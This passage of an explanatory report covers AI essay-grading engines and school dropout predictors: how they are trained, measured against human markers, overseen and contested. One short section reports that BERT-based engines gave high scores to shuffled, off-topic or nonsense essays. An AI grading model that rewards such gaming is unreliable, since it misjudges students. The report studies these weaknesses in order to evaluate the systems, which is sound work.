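# Grading and Dropout-Prediction AI in Schools: Specification, Monitoring and Oversight

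## Grading engines and dropout predictors in schools

A grading engine is software that assigns a score to a student's written answer. It may use measured features of the text, a trained neural network or a prompted language model. A dropout predictor is a model that estimates the chance that a student will not finish school or a college programme on time. An early warning system consists of the predictor, its reports and any follow-up that staff provide.

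Grading engines and dropout predictors both apply patterns from old records to new students. People choose the records and decide what the model should reproduce or predict. They also decide how the result is used, such as for an entry on a report card or a call from a counsellor.

### One student's essay

Take a seventh-grader in Texas who sat the state reading and writing test in April 2024 and typed an essay about a passage. Work on scoring that essay had begun long before. Texas tries out new questions in field tests that do not count towards anyone's results. For all eight essay questions in the spring 2024 tests, the first version of the engine came from answers that students wrote in 2022 field tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. (STAAR is the state's testing programme, and RLA stands for reading language arts.)

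People scored the field-test answers first. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators meet to apply the rubric, the written scoring rules, to a selection of answers. They agree on a score for each answer and pick "anchor" answers that clearly illustrate each score point. Human scorers study the anchors, practise, and must pass a qualifying set. The engine is trained on the field-test answers and the scores people gave them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency gathered 3,000 answers for this training and that each went through two rounds of human scoring.

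In April the engine gave the seventh-grader's essay its first score, with up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions. It also computed a confidence value, an estimate of how likely its score was to match a human scorer's. What happened next depended on the essay:

- If it had fewer than nine words, it got a zero and no person read it.
- If the engine marked it as unusual, for example because its vocabulary did not overlap with the training answers, it went to an expert human scorer.
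- If the confidence value fell in the lowest tenth, it went to a human scorer.
- About one answer in ten went to a human scorer at random, as a check on the engine.

Routing means sending unusual or uncertain answers to a person. The engine's score stood unless a person scored the essay, in which case the person's score replaced it.

The essay points then went into the student's total, scale score and performance level. They also mattered to her school, because Texas bases its A–F ratings of schools and districts partly on test results. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that 11 districts and campuses were due for higher ratings after a round of rescoring in 2026.

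### One student's attendance record

An eighth-grader might, for example, have missed 24 days of school by March. The attendance records her school keeps for its own purposes also go into a dropout predictor, along with her test scores and other facts about her. Suppose the model estimates a 45% chance that she will not graduate on time. Her school has decided to look at every student above 40%, so her name appears on a list.

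A dropout predictor's risk score does not by itself determine how a school should respond. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* gives the example of a student with a high predicted risk and low attendance. The school can respond with a programme known to improve attendance. But a counsellor might know that the student missed a month because she was in hospital and has since returned, and decide that no action is needed.

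The eighth-grader's dropout prediction is harder to check than the essay's score. A second reader can score the essay the same week and show whether the engine and a person agree. The school must wait more than four years to learn whether the student graduates on time, and by then the counsellor's help, if she received it, may have changed the outcome.

### How a model learns from past examples

An *input* is a recorded fact that the model uses, such as days absent or sentence length. The *target* is the quantity the model is meant to reproduce or predict. For the Texas engine, the target is the score a human would give, and in the eighth-grader's case it is on-time graduation. The *training data* are past cases with both the inputs and the target on record, such as old essays with their scores or former students whose outcomes the school knows.

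A simple dropout predictor might multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a chance of dropping out between 0 and 100%. To train it, the computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates a chance for every former student, compares those chances with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling. A neural network has vastly more weights, but the procedure is much the same. The developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training, since a good fit to the training cases is little evidence that it will predict new ones well. In spring 2024 the developers of the Texas engine held back about 15% of their human-scored sample for this test.

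Training a model on labelled examples is called supervised learning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate it with a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. In schools, some labels record events, such as a graduation date, but an essay score is a judgement on which two competent markers can disagree. An engine that copies the markers well therefore also copies any errors they share.

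To use predicted chances to decide which students to call, someone has to set a *threshold*, the score at which the school flags a student. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a flagged student who would have finished on time, and a *missed student* is one who was not flagged and did not finish on time.

Some invented numbers show the trade. Suppose a school has 200 ninth-graders, of whom 30 will not finish on time if nobody steps in.

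| Threshold | Students flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 20% chance | 70 | 26 | 44 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold finds six more students who need help but adds 29 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many students the counsellors can see and how being flagged affects students who don't need help. The model has no information on either, so people must decide. Grading engines have thresholds too. Texas sets its cut-off at the lowest tenth of confidence values, which determines how many doubtful answers reach a human reader, and each extra reader costs money.

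### Two phrases in the official definitions

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines artificial intelligence as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The wording follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

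"Human-defined" refers to the goal, not the steps for reaching it, and the same statute describes machine learning as learning from data "without being explicitly programmed". Nobody at the Texas agency specified how many points to deduct for a missing conclusion. People in effect set the goal of matching human scores, and training found weights that did so. Wisconsin's education department likewise chose to predict a combined outcome, dropping out or taking more than four years to graduate from high school. A student who needed one extra year therefore counted the same as one who left for good. If the department had chosen a different outcome, its model would have flagged different students.

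In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to include "explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Union's AI Act uses the same words. The revision covers goals that nobody wrote down but that can be inferred from the training data or the system's behaviour. The European Commission also separates a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. This distinction is useful in schools because a system could meet its objective and still fail in its purpose. A grading engine's objective is to match human scores, while its purpose is to report how well students write. A dropout predictor's objective is to estimate dropout risk accurately, while its purpose is to get help to students in time.

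Under the EU definition, an AI system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness here means self-learning, where the system changes its own behaviour while in use, so the same input may later produce a different result. The Commission reads "may" as making this optional, so a *frozen model*, whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use, can still be an AI system under the Act. A rule written entirely by people, such as flagging every student below 90% attendance, would probably fall outside the definition on its own. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

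Many AI systems in schools do not learn while in use. Texas officials stress that their grading engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, and they say this makes it different from generative AI such as ChatGPT (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The distinction is weak, because a language model with fixed parameters does not learn between essays either.

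The engine does not learn on its own, but its developers can change it. During the spring 2024 test period, they reprogrammed the model for every question, using answers that human scorers had just marked, and then ran all the answers through the new versions. An essay could get one score in the first pass and another in the second. The developers made this change on a schedule and could document it. A dropout predictor can likewise keep fixed weights until somebody refits it to more recent students.

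### Who does what

The vendor builds and runs the software. In Texas, Cambium Assessment and Pearson do the scoring under the state agency's direction, and the engine is Cambium's. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that New Jersey also has a two-year, $58.7 million contract with Cambium, and that a third company, Measurement Incorporated, supplies and trains the human scorers.

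The education authority decides what the vendor must deliver. The Texas Education Agency requires the engine to agree with human scorers as often as those scorers agree with one another, and to produce a similar spread of scores. It also sets the rules for answers that get an automatic zero. Some of these decisions come up during purchasing. In the State of New Jersey's *Responses to Bidder Questions*, one company wrote that it understood the state preferred automated scoring, and asked whether it would have to retrain its engines on New Jersey students. An authority can also be the supplier, as in Wisconsin, where it provided a dropout predictor to school districts.

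In EU law, the *provider* develops a system or places it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it.

Schools and districts supply the records, give the tests, and receive and act on the results. Teachers have limited say over state test scores. In Texas, they sit on the committees that review questions and choose anchor answers, but they do not score their own students' tests. Teachers, counsellors and college advisers usually have no part in building a dropout predictor but decide whether to act on its flags.

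The student provides the essay and the attendance record, and bears the consequences of a wrong score. Her family has limited power to challenge it. A Texas parent who doubts a score can raise it with the district, but only the district's testing staff can request a human rescore. There is a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Dallas had to pay $50 for each test that did not improve, so it limited the number it sent back.

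### Where schools use these systems

Teachers use AI to help grade classwork (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*), but the clearest public numbers are for state tests.

Texas began using its engine in December 2023. In spring 2024 the engine handled 9,690,388 written answers in reading language arts and alone determined the final score for about 72% of them. (The agency's published shares, 72.2% for the engine and 28.2% for people, add up to 100.4%.) The state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. People still score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests. Texas was still using the system in 2026. An agency spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring the essays by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results.

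Massachusetts uses more human scoring for older students' essays. In grades 3–8, an engine gives each essay its first score and human scorers give 10% of them a second, a check known as a read-behind. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education describes these arrangements in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, last updated in September 2025. From spring 2027, the tests for grades 3–8 will add questions that require answers of one or two paragraphs, which a combination of engine and human scorers will mark, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

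New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026, and the state's largest teachers' union objected to the news that AI would score most of the writing. The state was already using automated scoring. Around 2016 it began pairing one human with one automated scorer for each piece of writing, according to Jeffrey Hauger, then its director of assessments. By the year before the new tests, an engine alone scored about 90% of essays, a state spokesperson said in a news agency story republished by Government Technology. Cambium's proposal for the new tests assumed that people would score 25% of responses. If that held, the human share may have risen, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 90% covers only essays and the 25% covers all written responses.

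Colleges use dropout predictors to direct advisers to students who may not complete a degree, and school systems use them from the middle grades onward. Wisconsin's predictor covered grades six to nine. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew its early warning dashboards on 12 October 2023 while it considered their future, and told districts to keep using local data to decide which students needed help.

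## What a grading engine is built to reproduce

A grading engine can match human scores and still be a poor measure of how well students write. This happens because of choices people make before the engine scores any answers.

### From the construct to the acceptance test

The *construct* is the ability a test should measure, such as building an argument from a passage. *Validity* is how far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that ability. Officials and subject experts define the construct, sometimes loosely. Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, cites research that found the constructs behind England's exams "very weakly described". When the description is weak, examiners rely on their own sense of what counts as good work in the subject.

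The rubric turns the construct into instructions for the marker. If a question has one right answer, she checks for a match. Under a points-based scheme, she counts the elements that earn credit. Under a levels-based scheme, she picks the description that best fits the answer, then chooses a mark within that level. Extended writing usually calls for levels-based judgement, which is where competent markers most often differ.

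Next the developers need a sample of answers. Texas collects them in field tests, but England's exam boards rarely try out questions in advance or reuse them, so they usually have no answers to a new question. Most students there also write by hand. Handwriting-recognition software that relies on a language model may replace a student's misspelling with a likelier word, and the engine would then mark something the student did not write.

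People then score the sample. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) describes a sequence much like the Texas one for American state tests generally, with human scoring before any model-building. When two people give different scores, somebody has to decide which counts as correct. It could be the first score, the average or the senior examiner's, and each choice gives the engine a slightly different target.

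The model learns the errors that markers share, but their random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers. If markers are sometimes a point too harsh and sometimes a point too generous, the model settles near the average, which can make it more consistent than any one marker. If most markers give long essays an extra point, the model learns to do the same.

The last step, the acceptance test on the held-back answers, also uses human scores. So the engine usually both learns from human scores and has to match them to pass.

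Joanna Williamson sets out four possible goals for a grading engine, which David Williamson, a researcher at the American testing organisation ETS, listed in 2013. An engine might predict the human score by whatever means work, complement human markers by covering some aspects of writing better than they do, replicate human marking, including its flaws, or improve on human marking. Agreement with human scores supports only the claim that an engine predicts them. To show that it improves on people, its developers would need some other measure of writing, such as students' marks in later courses.

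### Four types of engine

The Ofqual paper compares four types of engine:

- **Feature-based engine.** Developers choose measurable features of the text, perhaps 1,500 of them, and training finds how much weight to give each.
- **Trained neural network.** The network works out its own features from marked answers.
- **Fine-tuned language model.** Developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, such as Google's BERT, and train it further on marked answers.
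- **Prompted language model.** A general-purpose model receives the mark scheme and the student's answer and returns a mark. It may also see a few marked examples, but nobody trains it for the task.

| | Feature-based | Trained neural network | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert trace how it reached a score? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the same answer always get the same score? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
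| Do its builders control the training data? | Yes | Yes | Only the marked answers | No |
| Can it learn bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it learn bias from other text? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The table comes from Joanna Williamson. In the last column, she puts "no" for bias from human marking, which holds when a model is given only a mark scheme. If the prompt also includes marked examples, the model could reproduce some of the markers' habits.

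Developers of a feature-based engine can exclude irrelevant features, but doing so may reduce agreement with human scores. Essay length is the standard example. Including it can raise agreement because it often helps predict human scores, even though no rubric awards points for length itself. Developers therefore have to choose between closer agreement and a cleaner link to the construct. With the other three types, nobody makes that choice directly, and researchers have to find out afterwards which qualities of an essay raise its score.

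Prompted models are attractive because one model can mark many different questions, including new ones. That would suit England, although Ofqual's rules do not allow AI as the sole marker. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), researchers at ETS, compared feature-based and generative scoring and concluded that generative scoring needs broader evidence, because nobody selected its features and its score is not a prediction of a human one. They want developers to document how they chose the prompt, whether scores stay the same over time and, where possible, what text the model learned from. This checking takes time and money, they warn, so the saving from prompted models may be smaller than it looks.

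Lorié and Dadey set stricter conditions for state tests: a scoring system must give the same score to the same answer, its developers must validate it against human ratings, and it must run in a secure environment under local control. A commercial chatbot on another company's servers would fail at least the last condition. A language model with downloadable weights, running on the test vendor's computers, could meet all three.

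### Quadratic weighted kappa by hand

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which the engine and a person give the same score. It treats a miss by one point and a miss by three points alike, and an engine can do well on it by giving everyone the most common score. *Quadratic weighted kappa* deals with both problems. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (2023) describes it as a frequent choice for judging essay-scoring systems. The formula is

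κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that the person scored i and the engine scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the number the person scored i times the number the engine scored j, divided by the total number of answers. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared gap between the two scores. Some versions divide every weight by the largest possible squared gap, but that constant cancels out. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

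Take ten invented essays on a scale from 0 to 3, and two engines.

| Essay | Person | Engine A | Squared gap | Engine B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
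| **Total** | | | **4** | | **9** |

The chance term comes from pairing each of the person's ten scores with each of Engine A's ten scores. The squared gaps of those 100 pairs add up to 122, or 12.2 for every ten pairs. Engine A's kappa is therefore 1 − 4/12.2 = 0.67. For Engine B, the squared gaps add up to 174, so its kappa is 1 − 9/17.4 = 0.48.

Engine B matches the person on nine essays out of ten and Engine A on only six, but Engine A has the higher kappa because it never misses by more than one point. An engine that gave every essay a 2 would match the person on four essays but have a kappa of 0.

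Kappa also depends on how spread out the scores are. In a class where nearly every essay earns a 2, chance agreement is high, so the same few one-point misses produce a lower kappa. This makes it hard to compare kappas from different groups of students.

### The usual limits and what guidance has added

David Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), gave guidelines for engines that complement human markers on high-stakes tests. Their ETS colleagues Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the three numerical limits that testing programmes took from them:

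- Kappa, or the correlation between engine and human scores, should be at least .70.
- Degradation should be less than .10. This is how far the engine's agreement with a person falls short of two people's agreement with each other.
- The standardised mean difference should be less than .15. This is the gap between the engine's average score and the human average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

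The .70 limit is based on the squared correlation, .49, which means that roughly half the variation in scores reflects the model and the rest is error. That is not a demanding standard, but the degradation limit partly compensates. If two people agree at .85, an engine at .72 passes the .70 limit but fails on degradation. If they agree at only .60, an engine that also reaches .60 fails the .70 limit, which is reasonable because the scores it has to match are themselves unreliable. The mean difference can show that an engine marks everyone too high even when it ranks students well.

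The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* used two of these measures, kappa and the standardised mean difference, along with exact agreement. But the 2012 guidelines were for engines used alongside human markers, and in Texas the engine alone decides most scores. Joanna Williamson quotes the guidelines' suggestion that "more stringent criteria may be advisable" for an engine that marks alone.

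Later ETS guidance moved away from fixed numbers. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) holds that no single threshold suits every test, and that each testing programme must justify its own based on the design of the test, the use of the scores and the harm that errors could do. It also calls for evidence beyond agreement with human markers.

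Another addition corrects for noise in the human scores. Imagine that a very large number of people marked the same answer. Their average is what ETS calls the human true score, T. The *proportional reduction in mean-squared error*, or PRMSE, measures how well the engine's score M predicts it:

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the engine does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe T, but if two people have marked the same sample of answers, researchers can use their disagreements to estimate the noise in a single human score and subtract it.

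On a two-point picture-description question in an English-language test, Casabianca and colleagues found that two people's scores correlated at .82. The engine's PRMSE was .986, so it predicted the average marker far better than one marker predicted another. On another question, kappa (.86) and the standardised mean difference (.01) were comfortably within the limits, but a PRMSE of only .25 showed a problem. In 2023 there was no agreed minimum for PRMSE, and calculating it requires double marking, which many programmes do only on a small scale. In this study, 568 of the 11,532 test takers had two human scores.

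Noisy human scores also limit the agreement that any engine can reach. If an engine predicted T perfectly, its correlation with one person's scores would be the square root of the correlation between two people's scores. If two people's scores correlate at .49, a perfect engine only just reaches .70. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives two such ceilings for kappa, which researchers can estimate for any dataset with two human scores per essay. A kappa of .70 may therefore be close to the best possible on one test and mediocre on another.

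### Does agreement make a score valid?

In April 2012 Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, presented a paper claiming that machines graded essays as well as expert human raters, and press releases spread the claim. Perelman (2024) criticised the study and called for the release of its test data. Vendors and officials still reason that because an engine's scores match those of human markers, and human markers measure writing, the engine measures writing too. This reasoning also needs two premises that people seldom state: that the engine matches the markers by scoring the same qualities they reward, and that students will write the same way once they know a machine is marking.

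Human markers can often justify different marks for the same essay. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out that agreement statistics cannot show how much error human scores contain, or of what kind. Two markers who both overrate fluent but empty writing can agree perfectly. The usual limits for these statistics may also allow too much error as a test adds written questions. The evidence for a grading engine can therefore be no stronger than the evidence for the human marking it is built to reproduce.

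Even with excellent markers, the engine might agree with them for the wrong reasons. Strong writers tend to write longer essays with a wider vocabulary, so an engine that measures only length and vocabulary could agree quite well with people who judge the argument. Joanna Williamson cites researchers who think automated scoring engines typically evaluate "only a small fraction" of what a definition of writing covers. She adds that, without further investigation, nobody could tell whether an opaque engine had scored only the first half of a student's answer.

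Two human graders differ mostly because of individual judgement, but the gap between an engine and a human grader may be partly systematic, and the same kind of student may lose a point every time. An average agreement figure can completely hide this pattern. Fairness tests can check whether such gaps fall on particular groups.

A language model's explanation of its mark may not describe how the model graded the work, and it can make a mark based on an irrelevant feature look reasonable.

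Students can also *game* an engine by writing to suit it. In 2023 Lottridge and colleagues reported that engines built on BERT gave undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and on-topic nonsense in complex language, and were more vulnerable to these than an older feature-based engine. An engine can therefore score ordinary essays acceptably and still fail on essays unlike any it was trained on. BERT dates from 2018, so the result doesn't show how today's models would treat such essays. Texas sends people the answers its engine marks as unusual, which should catch crude attempts at gaming.

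Subtler gaming is harder to catch. A student who learns that long sentences raise her score will write them, and her teacher may coach her to. David Williamson and colleagues criticised the research on automated scoring for largely ignoring this. Developers who test an engine on essays written for a human reader learn little about essays written for a machine.

Defenders of automated scoring can answer that human marking has every one of these faults. Markers are inconsistent, they respond to irrelevant features, and nobody can see how they reach a judgement. Zerilli and colleagues made this case for AI in general in 2019, arguing that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. This answer defeats any demand that an engine be perfect or fully explainable, since no human marker is. A pupil whose essay would otherwise go to one tired marker might well be better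 off with a consistent engine.

Joanna Williamson counters this with an argument from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. Because individual judgement is unreliable, exam boards train their markers, have them practise on the same scripts, monitor their marks and replace those whose marking drifts. A fair comparison between an engine and human marking therefore has to include the checks on both.

A bias against short sentences also affects more students when it is in an engine than when one marker holds it, because the engine grades everyone who sits the test and the marker grades only a few hundred scripts. The assessment researcher Paul Newton argues that the public forgives random error in exams more readily than bias, because random error favours nobody in particular. Replacing many inconsistent markers with one consistent engine reduces random error but may increase bias.

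The Ofqual paper also argues that current AI lacks the understanding a human reader has. Philosophers dispute what understanding requires, but the case against relying on agreement doesn't depend on the answer. Developers can directly test what an engine rewards by changing only an essay's length or only its argument and checking whether the score changes.

Some researchers would accept a partial explanation of an engine's scores. Ferrara and Qunbar proposed in 2022 that a score is valid if a significant portion of the engine's features are explainable and relevant to the construct, and the engine's scores are at least as accurate as human ones. No one has yet settled how much counts as significant. Like nearly all the guidance since 2012, their proposal requires more than agreement with human scores.

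### How well language models mark essays

Most of the recent studies prompt general-purpose models to mark university essays. Those essays are longer than state-test answers and are marked out of 100, so the results are weak evidence about an engine trained on thousands of answers to one question.

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (2026) is one of the more careful studies. The project team had three models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mark 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments at three UK universities. The Claude and ChatGPT versions were the latest as of April 2026, according to the University of Cambridge (2026). The team tried 27 prompts on each model, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about the usual spread of marks, and the steps the model should follow. They used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt,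 then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. UK degrees fall into classes such as a First, for marks of 70 and above, and an Upper Second, for marks in the 60s.

| University | Same degree class as human mark | Average gap, in marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

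None of the three reaches .70, and the figures may slightly overstate the models' performance because they include the essays the team used to choose the prompts. But two people marking essays often agree only moderately too, and OPRAISE judged the Cambridge figure close to the agreement expected between two human markers. The figure was lower at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge with the same models and method, which is a good reason for a university not to rely on another's results.

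Repeatability was less of a problem than the Ofqual table might suggest. When OPRAISE had 100 of the essays marked again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with one another more closely than with people, with a kappa above .74 for each pair of models. They seem to mark in similar ways, which makes one language model a poor check on another.

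The models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they marked an essay several points lower than a person who gave it 75, and several points higher than a person who gave it 50. They also gave higher marks to longer essays, more complex sentences and a wider range of words, while the human marks had almost no relation to these features. The effects were small, and a wide vocabulary can be part of good writing. Even so, an agreement figure alone would not reveal this gap between objective and construct.

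Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found stronger compression. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words under four conditions. In the first, the model was given the rubric and a single essay. In the second, it marked all the essays in the same chat. The last two added human marks for it to learn from, one with written feedback and one without.

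The human average was 66.1. The models averaged higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and condition, by up to 7.3 marks, though one of those differences was not statistically significant. The exception was GPT-5.1 Instant with only the rubric and one essay, which averaged 3.6 marks lower than the human markers. Marking all the essays in one chat inflated the marks most. On individual essays, the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it.

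In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, an essay that a human marked 50 would get about 66 from the language models, and one that a human marked 80 would get about 67. Some of this narrowing would happen with any second marker. Each essay had one human marker, and an essay given 80 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, so another person would also tend to mark it lower. But a second person's marks should be about as spread out as the first person's. The language models' overall marks were less spread out than the human marks in all eight combinations, so the models themselves cause part of the narrowing.

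Han and Zheng (2026) also report that AutoMarkGPT, a language-model grading system, gave more consistent and generally higher scores than human raters, with mild fluctuation over time. In the OPRAISE study, though, the models gave weak essays higher marks than human raters did and strong essays lower marks, with the change occurring somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s. Whether a model raises a class's average may therefore depend on how strong the class's essays are.

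Results are better for some tasks. Among the work that Kay and colleagues review, Flodén reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's grades on university exams correlated strongly with teachers' grades. In 2026, Tensen and colleagues found very poor agreement on doctoral theses. Henkel and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4, an older model, matched expert raters on short answers without fine-tuning. The ETS researchers found the evidence for GPT-4's essay scores too weak for official use unless a feature-based engine or a person also scored the essay.

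These findings may not hold for newer models. OPRAISE limits its figures to the versions it tested, and AI companies have since released newer ones. The study recommends that universities repeat the test with the exact model they are considering and their own students' essays.

### England's 2020 exam grades

England's most contested school algorithm calculated grades without analysing essays. It was used in 2020, when the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams, including A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places. The education secretary directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Each school sent the exam boards a grade for every student in each subject and ranked its students. Overall, the teachers' grades were far higher than the grades awarded in earlier years.

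Ofqual responded with a statistical model. It was not machine learning: people wrote the formula. For each subject in a school, the share of students who would get a given grade was roughly

P = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The term q is the share predicted for the 2020 class from its earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the previous classes, and r is the fraction of the 2020 class whose earlier results were on record. The model then assigned grades in the order of the school's ranking.

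Suppose a school has 20 physics students and its results have usually included one A*, the top grade, and two fails. If this year's class has earlier results similar to those of previous classes, q − p is close to zero and the school again gets one A* and two fails. A second brilliant student gets an A, and the two students ranked lowest fail, even if both would have passed. Teachers' proposed grades had no effect in classes this large. Only very small classes kept their teachers' grades, and slightly larger ones got a blend of teachers' and calculated grades.

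When students received their A-level results on 13 August, nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual agreed to give students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019.

The calculated grades came close to the national profile that the education secretary wanted. There was a serious case for that goal, because universities and employers compare students from different years. Some schools' teachers are also more generous than others, so accepting teachers' grades would reward students for having a lenient teacher. But holding the distribution steady made a student's result depend heavily on how earlier students at her school had done, and nothing in her own work could lift her above the best grade the formula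 gave her school. A more accurate forecast of each school's results would not have solved that problem. Ofqual tested its approach by predicting the 2019 grades, with students ranked by their actual exam marks, so the test could not show how well teachers would rank their students without an exam.

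## What a dropout predictor is built to predict

England's 2020 formula tied a student's grade to the results of earlier students at her school. A dropout predictor's assessment of a student is also based on earlier students. Its designers choose which earlier students to include, which facts about them to use, and which outcome to predict, and each choice changes which students it flags.

### Which outcome

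Dropping out is hard to define because a student may leave at 16 and return at 18, move to another state, or earn a GED, a certificate that American students can gain by exam instead of a diploma. *Do We Know Who Will Drop Out?* (Bowers, Sprott and Taff, 2013) reviewed 36 studies and found that they counted these students differently. A Philadelphia study counted students who transferred out of the district as dropouts because nobody could trace what became of them, which helps explain its dropout rate of 57%. Several other studies counted students with a GED as dropouts because a GED is worth less than a diploma in later life.

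Wisconsin's predictor predicted whether a student would graduate on time, counting from when she entered high school. A student who repeated eighth grade and then finished high school in four years counted as a success. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019) describes a predictor from Infinite Campus, a company that sells student-record software. Its target includes repeating a grade and being expelled as well as dropping out, so the same student would count as a failure.

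The target can also be narrower. Alam (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance High School Dropout Prediction and Prevention*, trained models on North Carolina records to find students who would leave in ninth or tenth grade. In Wisconsin, most dropouts leave in eleventh or twelfth grade, according to *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, a fact sheet from the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI). A model with Alam's target would count most of these students as non-dropouts.

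The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction ran a second predictor for college and career readiness, which it defined by college enrolment and scores on the ACT, a college admission test. The two systems used much the same records, but a student likely to graduate on time and unlikely to enrol in college could be low-risk in the first and high-risk in the second.

Colleges usually predict whether a student will leave. *Predicting Student Dropout in Higher Education* (Aulck, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 30% of first-year students at American four-year colleges do not return for a second year. It uses a single term of grades to predict departures from one large public university. In a college's own records, a student who transfers to a better course elsewhere can look the same as one who has given up on a degree.

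### At what age

An earlier prediction leaves more time to help a student but is usually less accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve. If one student who will not finish and one who will are each picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks the first as riskier. Random guessing gives an AUC of .5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Psyridou, Prezja and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Predicts Upper Secondary Education Dropout*, followed Finnish students and reached an AUC of .61 with data up to grade 6 and .65 with data up to grade 9. The Infinite Campus model scored much higher, but its AUC also rose with age, from .896 for sixth-graders to .953 for twelfth-graders. (The two studies predict different outcomes in different countries, so only the trend within each is informative.)

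The age at which students are screened also affects which ones a model can find. If a girl does well until her attendance collapses in tenth grade, no list drawn from middle-school records will include her. A twelfth-grade list might, but by then she may have only months to make up the missing credits.

### How Wisconsin built its predictor

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. According to Jared Knowles's *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015), by 2015 it was giving predictions for nearly 225,000 students in grades six to nine at the start and end of each school year. Knowles helped create the system and limited it to data that the state already required schools to report.

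Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, obtained nearly a decade of the system's data and models. The more than 40 inputs covered:

- attendance and days enrolled
- reading and mathematics scores on state tests
- suspensions, expulsions and the type of incident
- changes of school or district during the year
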